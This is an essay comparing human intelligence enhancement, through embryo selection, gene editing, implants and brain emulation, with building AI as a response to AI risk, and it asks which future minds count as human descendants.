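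His most interesting argument is that doing great good takes more understanding than doing great harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to build a working reactor. Similarly, aligned AGI is harder to build than AGI that need not be aligned, and people may get only one attempt, with no chance to learn by trial and error. Greater intelligence should therefore help good projects more than bad ones.

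Benson-Tilsen's second essay gives reasons why smarter humans might help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments, see at once what works, and combine one new idea with dozens of old ones. Many moderately clever people can do this in parallel. Alignment researchers mostly can't study the thing they are worried about, because it doesn't exist yet. Much of their progress comes from learning why an approach fails, and a newcomer has to absorb those failures before doing anything useful. He compares this to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science where whole families of proof are known to fail. Alignment also depends on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ predicts poorly.

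Even speeding up AGI research and alignment research equally might not help. Suppose that at the present pace people would learn to build AGI in 20 years and to align it in 40. If everyone works twice as fast, they learn to build it in 10 years and to align it in 20. Alignment still comes second, and the world has ten fewer years before AGI can be built. If AGI research is effectively halted, the same speedup cuts the wait for alignment from 40 years to 20 without bringing AGI closer. So the need for more ideas to get good outcomes is a reason for enhancement mainly when something else is holding AGI back.

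How well a halt would do this depends on the kind of research. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Inspectors can find a data centre by its demand for power and chips, but someone doing Blue research may need only a home computer and some friends to discuss ideas with. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would speed it up more, and a treaty would have more trouble stopping it. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research as well as large training runs, but having many more geniuses would make that ban harder to enforce.

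### Whether abundance would weaken the motive

People who want AGI often say that it would cure diseases, lengthen lives and make everything cheaper. Benson-Tilsen thinks that millions of human geniuses could deliver much of this, which would leave less reason to risk building AGI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI developers, and it might treat its clever children better. He suspects, though he calls this speculative, that some researchers end up in AI because being bullied or stifled at school left them with little faith in other people.

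But the people building AGI have motives besides public benefit. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen notes that the field offers money and status, and that people still join it after years of loud warnings. Enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and could be drawn by the same rewards. AI companies could deliberately recruit them. The companies might also hurry if they expected enhanced people to replace them or shut them down, and a government without enhancement might race to build AGI to keep up with one that had it.

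So abundance would weaken the public case for AGI more than it would change the minds of people who want to win. It would also come late, because the children would have to grow up before they could cure diseases, while the fear of being overtaken could start as soon as the technology looked likely to work.

### Whether smarter researchers would stop

Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger of AGI sooner, just as someone comfortable with exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases of an epidemic and know when to be afraid. A sufficiently smart researcher might find the danger vivid enough to stop working on AGI, much as a person who understands how HIV spreads recoils from a used needle although the virus is invisible. Researchers would also face social pressure, because the critics they can dismiss today as not understanding the technology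 would be harder to dismiss if they were plainly smarter and better informed.

A reader of the second essay objected that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145, whom the reader estimated at about 11 million, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. If so many very intelligent people have failed to act, intelligence may do little for what the reader called strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and respond sensibly. Someone replied that the figure was too high because it assumed the average IQ of rich countries for the whole world, and the reader's later estimates were lower. The argument still holds with a few million.

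This is a serious problem for the programme but doesn't refute it. The 11 million include people who have never thought about AI and others who have and disagree. They also fall well short of the people Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But if ordinary geniuses are no wiser than anyone else about AI, the hope that greater ones will be is a guess. Benson-Tilsen compares the risk to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, it might do little damage, but with the strength alone it would be a disaster. People who pay for enhancement may also be more reckless than average, and their children may learn from them.

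Benson-Tilsen's general answer to objections of this kind is that the problems they raise are hard, so solving them will take brainpower. He would say this of changing society if it steers clever people into dangerous work, and of spreading wisdom if people need that more than IQ. He may be right each time, but the same answer could be given to any objection. It helps only if the extra thinkers repair society before society puts them to work on AGI.

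### Who gets to be smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of carefully chosen people in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to good people is largely infeasible and ethically problematic, so he assumes anyone can have it. He calls this a stricter test, because he can't just assume the new geniuses will work on the right things.

He also favors wide access because enhancing everybody would strengthen the majority. Most people don't want anyone to take reckless risks with AI, and majorities usually keep deviant minorities in check. If only a few people were enhanced, they could escape regulation or start to deviate themselves. Even with open access, the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes together and persuade everyone else to trust them.

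A small chosen team can be selected for its motives but concentrates power, while the open-access plan spreads power but also supplies AI companies with recruits. Benson-Tilsen's arguments about abundance and majorities give little support to a small team, because it could not make the whole world rich or form a majority.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers a joking "three-line proof". Making people less smart wouldn't reduce the risk from AI. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest one. So making people smarter would probably reduce the risk.

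He takes this from *The Reversal Test* (2006), in which the philosophers Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with cheaper but unreliable service. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, and about 60% preferred the one they already had. Fewer than 6% of those with reliable service chose the other group's combination.

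Their test looks for this bias in several steps:

1. Somebody judges that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same person whether lowering it would be good.
3. If lowering it would also be bad, the person is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be surprising if the present value happened to be one.
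5. The person therefore owes an explanation. If none is available, status quo bias is a reasonable suspicion.

The test moves the burden of proof without settling the question, and some opponents can carry that burden. If a treatment made everybody four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious gain, so leaving height alone makes sense. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level of intelligence:

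- Evolution may have found the best level. They reply that conditions have changed. Food is plentiful, so a hungrier brain costs little, and caesarean sections make larger heads less dangerous at birth. Evolution also favours reproduction, which is different from a good life.
- The change itself may be too costly, as it might be if the United States went metric. They reply that people would pay this cost once and keep the benefit.
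- The outcome may be too uncertain. They reply that surprises can be good, and that smarter people could protect everyone from other dangers, such as pandemics.
- Morality may concern only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do, so nobody has a duty to create cleverer ones. They reply that existing people would gain from a more capable younger generation.

Their second thought experiment is the double reversal test. A poison in the water will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If people would welcome the gain then, it is hard to see why they should refuse the same gain today, when there is no poison.

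Bostrom and Ord also apply the simple test to unequal access. Few people who object to enhancement for the rich think the world would improve if the rich suffered mild brain damage. They also ask whether, when only elites could learn to read, nobody should have. These comparisons work better against a complaint about fairness than against Benson-Tilsen's fear that a small enhanced group would seize control.

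AI makes the test less decisive. In the first line, Benson-Tilsen assumes that a less intelligent humanity would be no safer, but it would also build AGI more slowly. Someone who thinks that extra brainpower helps AGI more than alignment can consistently say that a little less of it would lower this one risk, and so passes the test. They don't easily fail the poisoned water example either. They would refuse to poison anyone, but perhaps only because it is wrong, and Bostrom and Ord set such moral constraints aside.

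Benson-Tilsen's second essay gives another answer, that society's ways of controlling dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change could break them. In Bostrom and Ord's terms, this is a transition cost. They reply that such a cost occurs only once, but that reply fails if the cost is extinction. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

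### One more step, or no end

If enhancement passes the test today, the result applies only to a small increase from the present level. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Someone might agree that 15 more IQ points would be good and reasonably doubt that 500 would be.

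They also extend the thought experiment to a long series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are now. They ask at which point it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or to keep the poison in the water. If there is no such point, the whole increase in intelligence was worthwhile.

This is the closest the test comes to supporting endless increase, but it still falls short. Each increase may be an improvement, but repeating the test doesn't show whether the improvements will continue indefinitely. At some level people might find a good reason to stop, such as a risk that grows with each increase, and stopping would then be consistent with the test. The test also assumes that the enhancement is medically safe, which may be harder to ensure as people move further from any brain that has existed before. So it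 supports taking the next step and asking again, which fits Hänni's advice to think afresh at every stage, but it gives no reason to rule out a stopping point in advance.

The test gives even less support to holding back from creating separate minds, because it concerns only the amount of intelligence and not its origin. A critic could apply it to AI and ask why the present level of machine intelligence should be the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the next steps could kill everyone, but someone who objected only to the machine's origin would need a different answer.

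### Would very intelligent humans be just as dangerous?

A reader of Soares's post *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* accused him of inconsistency. Soares distrusts AI because nobody can take such a complicated system apart and verify how it works, but nobody can do that with a brain either. So the reader argued that a person who fears smarter machines could not be comfortable with "300+ IQ humans" who still had ordinary animal instincts and a desire for status. The reader thinks neural networks are more robust than Soares allows and would trust machines more. Soares could also become consistent by trusting enhanced humans less.

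Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to shared human brains and emotions. They also reply, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that their researchers would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and give them an institution with good incentives. They accept that fearing a power grab is reasonable, but they think this problem is hard in a familiar way, whereas nobody understands the minds that AI companies are now growing.

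Biology is a further safeguard. A participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* who works on gene editing pointed out that an engineered genius can't make a million copies of himself in a few hours. But the participant worried about manipulation, since smarter people are better at getting what they want and often get it through others. Editing might reduce sociopathic tendencies, but the genetics of personality is complicated, and researchers would need much more data to attempt it.

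The reply is good enough for the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. An IQ of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above average on the usual scale, which is far above a step or two beyond von Neumann. But the reply works only if the enhancement is modest, and the proposal has no planned stopping point. If humanity keeps increasing its own intelligence, it will eventually produce the people the reader was worried about, and by then their brains may not be recognisably human. Hänni can therefore use this reply only for the early steps.

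### How long the restraint would last

The programme supports the proposal with an urgent reason to avoid creating separate minds now, one that doesn't depend on valuing human descent for its own sake. It also gives people who would reject endless self-improvement a reason to fund its early stages. But the restraint has an end condition. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development can go ahead without the dangers they list, and Yudkowsky and Soares think somebody could solve alignment.

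A stricter condition could make the restraint last much longer. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess argues that a truly autonomous machine could rewrite its moral code and get around any safety device. He would put off creating one indefinitely, until people are completely certain it would do no harm. If he is right about autonomy, they could never be certain, so the delay would in practice be permanent. But Bess thinks human biological enhancement is also heading towards similarly unpredictable beings. Anyone who uses his standard to permanently rule out minds not descended from humans will therefore find it hard to justify unlimited enhancement.

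If the enhanced researchers solved alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares would want humanity to build superintelligent AI. Anyone who still opposed building it would need a reason other than the danger, such as valuing human descent for its own sake.

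## Embryo selection, gene editing and implants: how far human intelligence could rise

Hänni wants humanity to keep getting smarter with no planned stopping point, but human biology may set a limit, and it makes the early steps slow. Benson-Tilsen hopes for 30 to 50 extra IQ points per person, and Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond von Neumann. Embryo selection, the only genetic method that companies already sell, would add perhaps 2 to 7 points, and the child would then need about twenty years to grow up. Other methods could in theory add far more, but nobody has made them work in humans.

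Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and usually transfers one embryo at a time. In embryo selection, a technician takes a few cells from each embryo before the transfer, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. This score adds up thousands of genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly a large study found it to be associated with the trait being selected for. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

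The expected gain over an average embryo of the same couple is roughly:

**gain = 15 × M × √(r²/2)**

- M is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where *n* is the number of embryos. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.
- r² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts.
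- The formula halves r² because siblings resemble one another, so only about half of the variation in scores occurs within a family. The square root turns a variance into a standard deviation.

With ten embryos and an r² of 0.10, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × 0.224, or about 5 points. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far. A better score helps more, but r² has to quadruple for the gain to double.

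The formula assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, but it generally does worse between siblings. Parents who pass on variants associated with longer schooling also tend to provide homes that encourage it. Researchers who study unrelated people therefore attribute some of the effect of those homes to the variants. Siblings grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help predict differences between them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers therefore need to check a score on pairs of siblings before anyone uses it to compare embryos. If a score with an r² of 0.10 among strangers performs within families like one with 0.05, the gain from ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 3.6.

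The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many embryos have abnormal chromosomes, fail to implant or are miscarried, and the parents then have to use the second or third best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis, modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. The best score of 2016 gave an expected gain of about 3 points for the top embryo of ten, but the realistic estimates for the two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

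### Why the estimates differ

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) gave a much higher figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reports an average gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, from a simulation of 10 million couples. Shulman and Bostrom took the standard deviation among siblings to be 7.5 points, which amounts to an r² of 0.5 in the formula. Their figure therefore assumes a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, which did not exist then and still does not.

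Five years later, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated how much parents could gain from the polygenic scores then available. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests to form 500 hypothetical couples, and simulated ten embryos for each. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, a more typical number for one round of IVF.

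The two papers therefore hardly disagree about the mathematics. Almost all of the difference comes from r², and recent disputes are about r² too.

In September 2026, the startup Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it claims has an r² of about 0.19 between siblings. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertises "14 IQ points", which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents choosing without the score would, on average, get an average embryo. Compared with that, the company's own figures put the gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five. The formula gives the same results for an r² of 0.19, so the company's figures are correct if the claimed r² is accurate.

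The input comes from Nucleus's own whitepaper. The company tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a verbal and numerical reasoning test, and then adjusted the result upwards because the test is imprecise. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic, puts the gain from ten embryos at 6 points even with the best score this kind of study could ever produce. A 6-point gain corresponds to an r² of about 0.14 in the formula. Different adjustments for imprecise tests might explain part of the disagreement, but an independent group would have to repeat the sibling comparison to settle it.

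| Share of variation predicted (r²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 (score that Karavani and colleagues used) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.10 (worked example) | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.14 (the critic's ceiling) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.19 (Nucleus's claim) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.50 (assumption by Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

These figures are averages, and results for individual families would vary widely. Karavani and colleagues calculate that, with an r² of 0.15 and average parents, the chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below 100. They also looked at height in 28 real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest height score was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

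Parents who select embryos for other traits as well as IQ will get a smaller gain in IQ. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. Genetic variants associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with autism and anorexia.

Almost no published evidence comes from actual children. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data on this kind of screening come from modelling. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports an estimate of a few hundred screened children by 2025, the oldest a little over five, so nobody can compare predictions with adult IQs before the late 2030s. Companies are selling the scores anyway, including Herasight, which screens for IQ among other things (Stein 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). The American Society for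 Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. In September 2026, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, Freedom Bunker reports. Nucleus said it would appeal.

### Repeating the choice over generations

If every couple's children gained 5 IQ points and the gain did not shrink from one generation to the next, four generations would add 20 points. If people had children at about 25, the fourth generation would be born about 75 years after the first was born, and would reach adulthood after about 95 years.

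This sum holds only if both parents in every couple come from selected families. A child inherits, on average, the midpoint of its parents' genetic advantages. Suppose one family selects in every generation, but its children always marry people whose families don't. The first generation gains 5 points. The second inherits half of that and adds 5, which makes 7.5. The third reaches 8.75 and the fourth about 9.4, but the gain never exceeds 10. Steady growth therefore requires most of a population to take part, or enhanced people to marry one another.

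Selection would also leave less difference between siblings to select from, because it makes favourable variants more common, though this would happen slowly with thousands of variants. The scores would become less accurate too, because they rely on genetic markers that merely sit near the variants that matter. Over generations, the reshuffling of DNA separates some markers from their variants, so researchers would have to keep recalculating the scores.

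A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 5 points, the share would nearly triple to about 0.38%, and a 20-point gain would raise it to about 4.8%. This is the strongest argument for ordinary embryo selection, but it depends on nearly everyone using IVF. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that IVF use is unlikely ever to exceed about 10% in the United States. If a tenth of parents took part, a 5-point gain would raise the number of people above 145 by less than a fifth. Shulman and Bostrom's abstract predicts "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, which seems about right.

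### Many generations in a dish

A laboratory could in principle get through several generations before anybody is born. The method, iterated embryo selection, has four steps, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes from Shulman and Bostrom:

1. Read the genes of a batch of embryos and pick the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
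3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

Each round would add about as much as one generation of ordinary selection. At 5 points a round, six rounds would add 30 points in three years, and ten rounds would add 50 points in five years. That covers Benson-Tilsen's whole range, though the child would still take twenty years to grow up.

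The second step, deriving eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, is the main difficulty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*. Researchers have done this in mice, but City News Service lists lab-grown human eggs among the technologies still in early research. It names Conception, a startup that is trying to turn blood cells into eggs. Iterated selection would need the whole cycle to work reliably many times in a row. Even one working cycle would be useful because it could give prospective parents hundreds of embryos to choose from, but the table shows that the gain would be modest.

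Parents would also be raising a child with little of their own DNA, because the laboratory would have to start from many donors to avoid inbreeding, and running the process separately for each couple might be too expensive. Someone who counts descent through genes can say that such a child descends from humans, but the parents may reasonably feel that the child hardly descends from them.

A more serious problem is that nobody could test the prediction without raising a child from the embryo. Researchers calibrate scores on people with ordinary combinations of variants, and after ten rounds an embryo's score would be far above anyone's in the data. The prediction might hold, or the variants might interact in ways not seen in any living person.

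### Rewriting the genes of an embryo

Embryo selection can only choose among variants that the parents or donors carry. Germline editing can introduce other variants by changing an embryo's DNA, and the embryo's descendants inherit the change. Scientists inject the embryo with a tool such as CRISPR, which finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts or alters it.

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, estimates in Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* that about 100 extra favourable genetic variants would raise IQ by 15 points. There are many thousands of such variants, and a person with all of them might be 100 standard deviations above average, or more than 1,000 IQ points.

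Every human so far has carried a middling mix of favourable and unfavourable genetic variants, and the best possible combination has never occurred. In the same way, someone who tosses 10,000 coins will nearly always get between 4,800 and 5,200 heads, and will come nowhere near 10,000 even after a very long series of attempts. Hsu admits that IQ scores may have no meaning at the level of the best combination, but he is confident that a person who had it would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

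The estimate assumes that small effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Hsu defends this assumption by pointing to farm animals, where breeding has shifted some populations by as much as 30 standard deviations. Broiler chickens, for example, are more than four times as large as they were in 1957. Karavani and colleagues cite broiler chickens as a warning, because breeding them for growth has caused serious health problems.

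Editing faces practical limits long before this. Scores need only predict a trait, but an editor has to change the variant that causes the effect, and researchers usually don't know which of several neighbouring variants that is. Each edit also risks damage elsewhere in the genome, and a 15-point gain would require about a hundred safe edits in one embryo. At the time of the comparison in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, editing could make only a few distinct changes. Writing a complete genome from scratch would avoid the need for edits, but the same analysis estimated that this would cost about a billion dollars and was decades away.

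The companies now working on embryo editing aim at much simpler targets. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, which tests its editors on stem cells from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases, work its chief executive calls "the very first step". Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, are caused by faults in a single gene and might need only one correction. Making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States, and the Chinese scientist who announced the first ones in 2018 went to prison for three years. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that an organisation Benson-Tilsen co-founded brought about 100 people together in Berkeley, where some hoped to engineer smarter children as well as healthier ones.

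### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) expects humans to bootstrap their way to superintelligence by rewriting their own genetic code, starting with individual genes, moving on to clusters, and eventually changing hundreds at a time. They would use narrow AI to "debug" the code, so that people and their tools improve one another. In a set of slides, *An Organic Singularity*, he asks whether humanity's successors will be our descendants, as they would be in this scenario.

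Enhanced people designing further enhancements would resemble Good's account of machines that design better machines, but the process would be much slower because each generation has to grow up. Suppose researchers need 10 years to design an improvement and the children who receive it need 20 years to grow up, so the first round takes 30 years. If each new generation designs twice as fast as the last, the next rounds take 25 years, then 22.5, and so on, but never less than 20. Ten rounds take about 220 years. If a machine's first redesign took one year and each later one took half as long as the one before, it could finish ten in under two years.

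Rounds can overlap, so each year's babies could receive better edits than those born the year before. But enhanced people can contribute to the research only once they have grown up, which delays the feedback needed for an intelligence explosion by about twenty years. Iterated selection can produce one large jump, but the children it produces must still grow up before they can contribute. Narrow AI could shorten the design work, but not the time children take to grow up.

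Biological enhancement could therefore bring steady progress over centuries, and probably some large jumps. Anything like an intelligence explosion would require adults to be able to improve themselves.

### Improving adults

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors already edit blood and liver cells to treat disease, but editing the brain is much harder. The edits would have to reach a large share of its roughly 86 billion neurons, carried by a virus or a tiny droplet of fat that can cross the blood-brain barrier without provoking the immune system. On Hsu's figure, a gain of 15 points would need about a hundred different edits in most of those cells. Even then, the gain might be much smaller than in an embryo, because many of the variants probably act while the brain is growing, and an adult brain has finished most of its growth. No published trial appears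 to have attempted this in healthy people, so nobody has measured a gain.

Brain implants record from neurons, stimulate them, or do both. In trials, they have let paralysed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text. This restores an ability that other people have, but it doesn't make anyone better at reasoning. An implant that did improve reasoning could give Pearce the fast loop he needs, because the effect could begin within months and engineers could replace the device with a better one every few years.

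Engineering may overcome the limits set by surgery and the number of electrodes. The harder limit, raised by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that nobody can yet read the format in which the brain stores skills and beliefs.

### Whether brains have a ceiling

Any brain made of neurons has some limit to its intelligence, because neurons are slow and use energy. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so signals take longer to cross a wider brain. A human brain uses about 20 watts. One twice as wide would have eight times the volume, and if its energy use grew in proportion, it would need about 160 watts, more than the whole body now uses at rest. It would also have to lose the extra heat. Caesarean births make larger heads easier to deliver, as Bostrom and Ord observe, but head size would still have a limit.

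Nobody knows how far above present humans this ceiling lies. Hsu's argument suggests there is a lot of room, since evolution has never produced the best combination even of the variants people already have. It also implies a limit, because the number of those variants is finite. Gene editing could add new ones, but they would still have to work in brain tissue, which signals slowly and uses a lot of energy. So the unaided ability of a biological human can probably rise a great deal, but not indefinitely.

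The proposal concerns humanity, though, and a group can do things that none of its members can. No single person could design and build an airliner. But adding people makes coordination harder, since ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other and a hundred people form 4,950. In some tasks, a large group is also a poor substitute for one person who thinks more deeply. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves. A better-organised team might have done better, but some ideas can probably only occur to a person who can hold all the parts in mind at once.

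Tools get around some of these limits. Writing lets people use more knowledge than anyone can remember, and mathematical notation lets them solve problems they could not hold in mind. These tools don't have to fit inside a skull, so people can keep inventing them after brains have stopped improving. This is the most plausible way for biological humans to keep getting smarter indefinitely, and it fits Hänni's view that ways of thinking are inventions.

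As tools take over more of the thinking, it becomes less clear whether the person or the tool is getting smarter. A mathematician who uses a notebook is still doing the mathematics. If a machine finds the proof, checks it and chooses the next problem, the mathematician is closer to a spectator, and the machine is one of the top thinkers that the proposal says not to build. People who reach the limits of their brains and still want to do the thinking themselves would need to run their minds on something faster than neurons, for example by copying their brains into a computer.

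## Brain emulations and Hanson's "mind children": which minds count as our descendants

A person who copied their brain into a computer might live on there, or might die and leave behind a program that resembles them. The proposal must address this question because it allows only minds descended from humans to grow without limit, and a program has no DNA. It must also address AI, because the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants too. If he is right, a rule against top thinkers not descended from humans would exclude hardly any machine that people are likely to build.

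### What an emulation requires

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think as that person did. In a 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson names three technologies that have to become good enough:

- Computers that are cheap, fast and able to do a great many things in parallel.
- Scanners that record an individual brain in enough detail to show what type each cell is and which cells it connects to.
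- Models of every kind of brain cell, showing how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

Engineers would then put a cell model in each place where the scan shows a cell, and run the models together. If the scan and the models are good enough, the emulation has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so it answers a question as the person would have. Nobody has to understand how the brain thinks, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read.

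Computers are the closest to ready. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina's circuits with computer vision programs. He estimated that a whole brain would need ten thousand supercomputers of that time, or about ten trillion computations a second. A single data-centre chip can now do more arithmetic than that, though a model that followed the chemistry inside each cell would need far more.

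Scanning is much further behind, and emulating a human remains a distant prospect in 2026. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet turned it into a model that does everything the worm does. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. In 2025 researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which contains about half a billion connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger. These maps come from dead tissue and give only rough clues to how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. A model of a particular person's memories would need that information.

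Some people talk as though mind uploading were close. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a recent Silicon Valley dinner party where all the guests worked in AI. According to one guest's paraphrase, the host said they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead.

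Moravec expected emulation to be the slow route, because examining working brains is tedious. He thought robots would reach human level sooner if engineers added abilities one at a time, roughly in the order animals evolved them. If he was right, people will be able to build separate minds long before they can copy a person, and a ban on separate minds would have to hold until copying becomes possible.

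### Six minds and five links

A later mind could be linked to people alive today in at least five ways. It might carry their genes, be one of them after a series of modifications, copy the structure of someone's brain, have been raised by humans, or have absorbed human culture. The table shows which of these links hold for six kinds of mind.

| Mind | Genes | Continuous modification | Copied structure | Upbringing | Culture |
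|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gene-edited child | Nearly all | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person with an implant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emulation | No | Only if the change was gradual | Yes | Remembered | Yes |
| Heavily edited emulation | No | Yes, from the emulation onwards | In part | Remembered, unless someone edits it out | Yes |
| AI trained on human writing | No | No | No | Loosely | Yes |

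An ordinary child lacks two of the links, because the child is neither a modified version of a living person nor a copy of a brain. A gene-edited child has the same links as any other child, because even a hundred changed variants are a tiny part of a three-billion-letter genome. A person with an implant starts out human and stays human, at least until the implant does most of the thinking.

The emulation is harder to classify. The original person's genes helped build the brain that engineers copied, but the emulation has no genes. It remembers a childhood lived in a biological body. Whether it counts as a modified person depends on how it was made. If a scanner destroys the brain and someone later starts a program, there is a clear break. Moravec thought it would probably be possible to preserve a person while replacing every part of their body and brain with something artificial. In that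 case, there need be no moment at which the old person stopped. The two methods could produce the same machine, so if continuous modification is the link that counts, one of two identical minds could be a descendant and the other not.

Suppose someone then edits the emulation by removing its need for rest, expanding its memory, dulling its capacity for grief and merging it with a copy that has spent years on other work. Each edit starts from the person who existed just before it, but after enough edits, little may remain of the structure that the scan recorded.

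An AI trained on human writing has human culture and very little else. Its developers reward some answers and discourage others, which is a bit like raising a child, and Hanson thinks the likeness is close. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases him as saying that adults pressure children to act as if they shared adult values, and that the children eventually acquire those values. Hanson sees no reason why this shouldn't work for AIs.

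### Where the proposal can draw its line

Culture can't mark the boundary by itself, because all six minds have it. Requiring human genes would rule out emulations, which Hänni wants to allow when they are smarter versions of individual humans. It would also let in strange cases, such as a mass of human brain cells grown in a tank and trained to design weapons. Requiring continuous modification would rule out children, unless the requirement applies to humanity as a whole rather than to each person.

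The proposal therefore needs a combined test. A mind descends from humans if someone made it by modifying, copying or raising a human. Under this test, a heavily edited emulation counts as a descendant but an AI does not.

A decent reason for putting it there is that each of the first five minds starts from a human embryo or a working human mind, so it begins with whatever makes people care about one another, even though nobody fully understands what that is. Developers build an AI from random numbers and a great deal of text, so it gets only as much of human nature as training happens to extract.

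But this reason is about where a mind starts, and an emulation that has been edited ten thousand times could have less in common with people today than an AI trained to imitate them. An emulation is also a file, so anyone who controls the computer can copy it, run it fast and alter it, much as they could with an AI. Someone who wants human descent as a safeguard should therefore also ask how much a mind has changed, how quickly, and whether anybody checked the changes. Someone who values descent for itself can worry less about these changes, just as English speakers still regard *Beowulf* as part of the history of their language even though they can't read it without lessons.

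Moravec drew his own line by ability. He would let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further, or to become a robot, would have to give up their legal status as a human, their vote, their state income and their right to live on Earth. In return they would get complete freedom in space and enough money to settle there. He thought superintelligence that kept growing was too dangerous for Earth, even if it had once been a person.

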